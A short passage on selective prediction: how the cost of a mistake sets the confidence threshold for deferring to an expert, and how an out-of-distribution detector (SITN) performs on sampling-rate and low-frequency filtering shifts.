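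The right confidence limit depends on how bad a mistake is, as Bomatter and Gouk note. If a mistake is c times as bad as a request for help, and the expert always answers correctly, the system should defer when the probability of an error exceeds 1/c. A limit of 60% is therefore right if a mistake is 2.5 times as bad as a request. If it is ten times as bad, the system should defer every case with confidence below 90%.

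To turn a log density into the probability that a prediction is correct, a developer could fit a curve from density to accuracy on labelled, held-out examples. The curve would be unreliable at low densities, where familiar examples are rare. For unfamiliar inputs, the developer has to choose a false-alarm rate instead, without knowing how many mistakes it will prevent.

The wrong sampling rate was also easy for SITN to detect, with an AUROC of 0.989. When the filter weakened only frequencies below 2 Hz, SITN's AUROC was 0.604. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SITN would probably miss most of those filtered segments, so the sampling-rate test does not show that the combined system would be safe under subtler changes.
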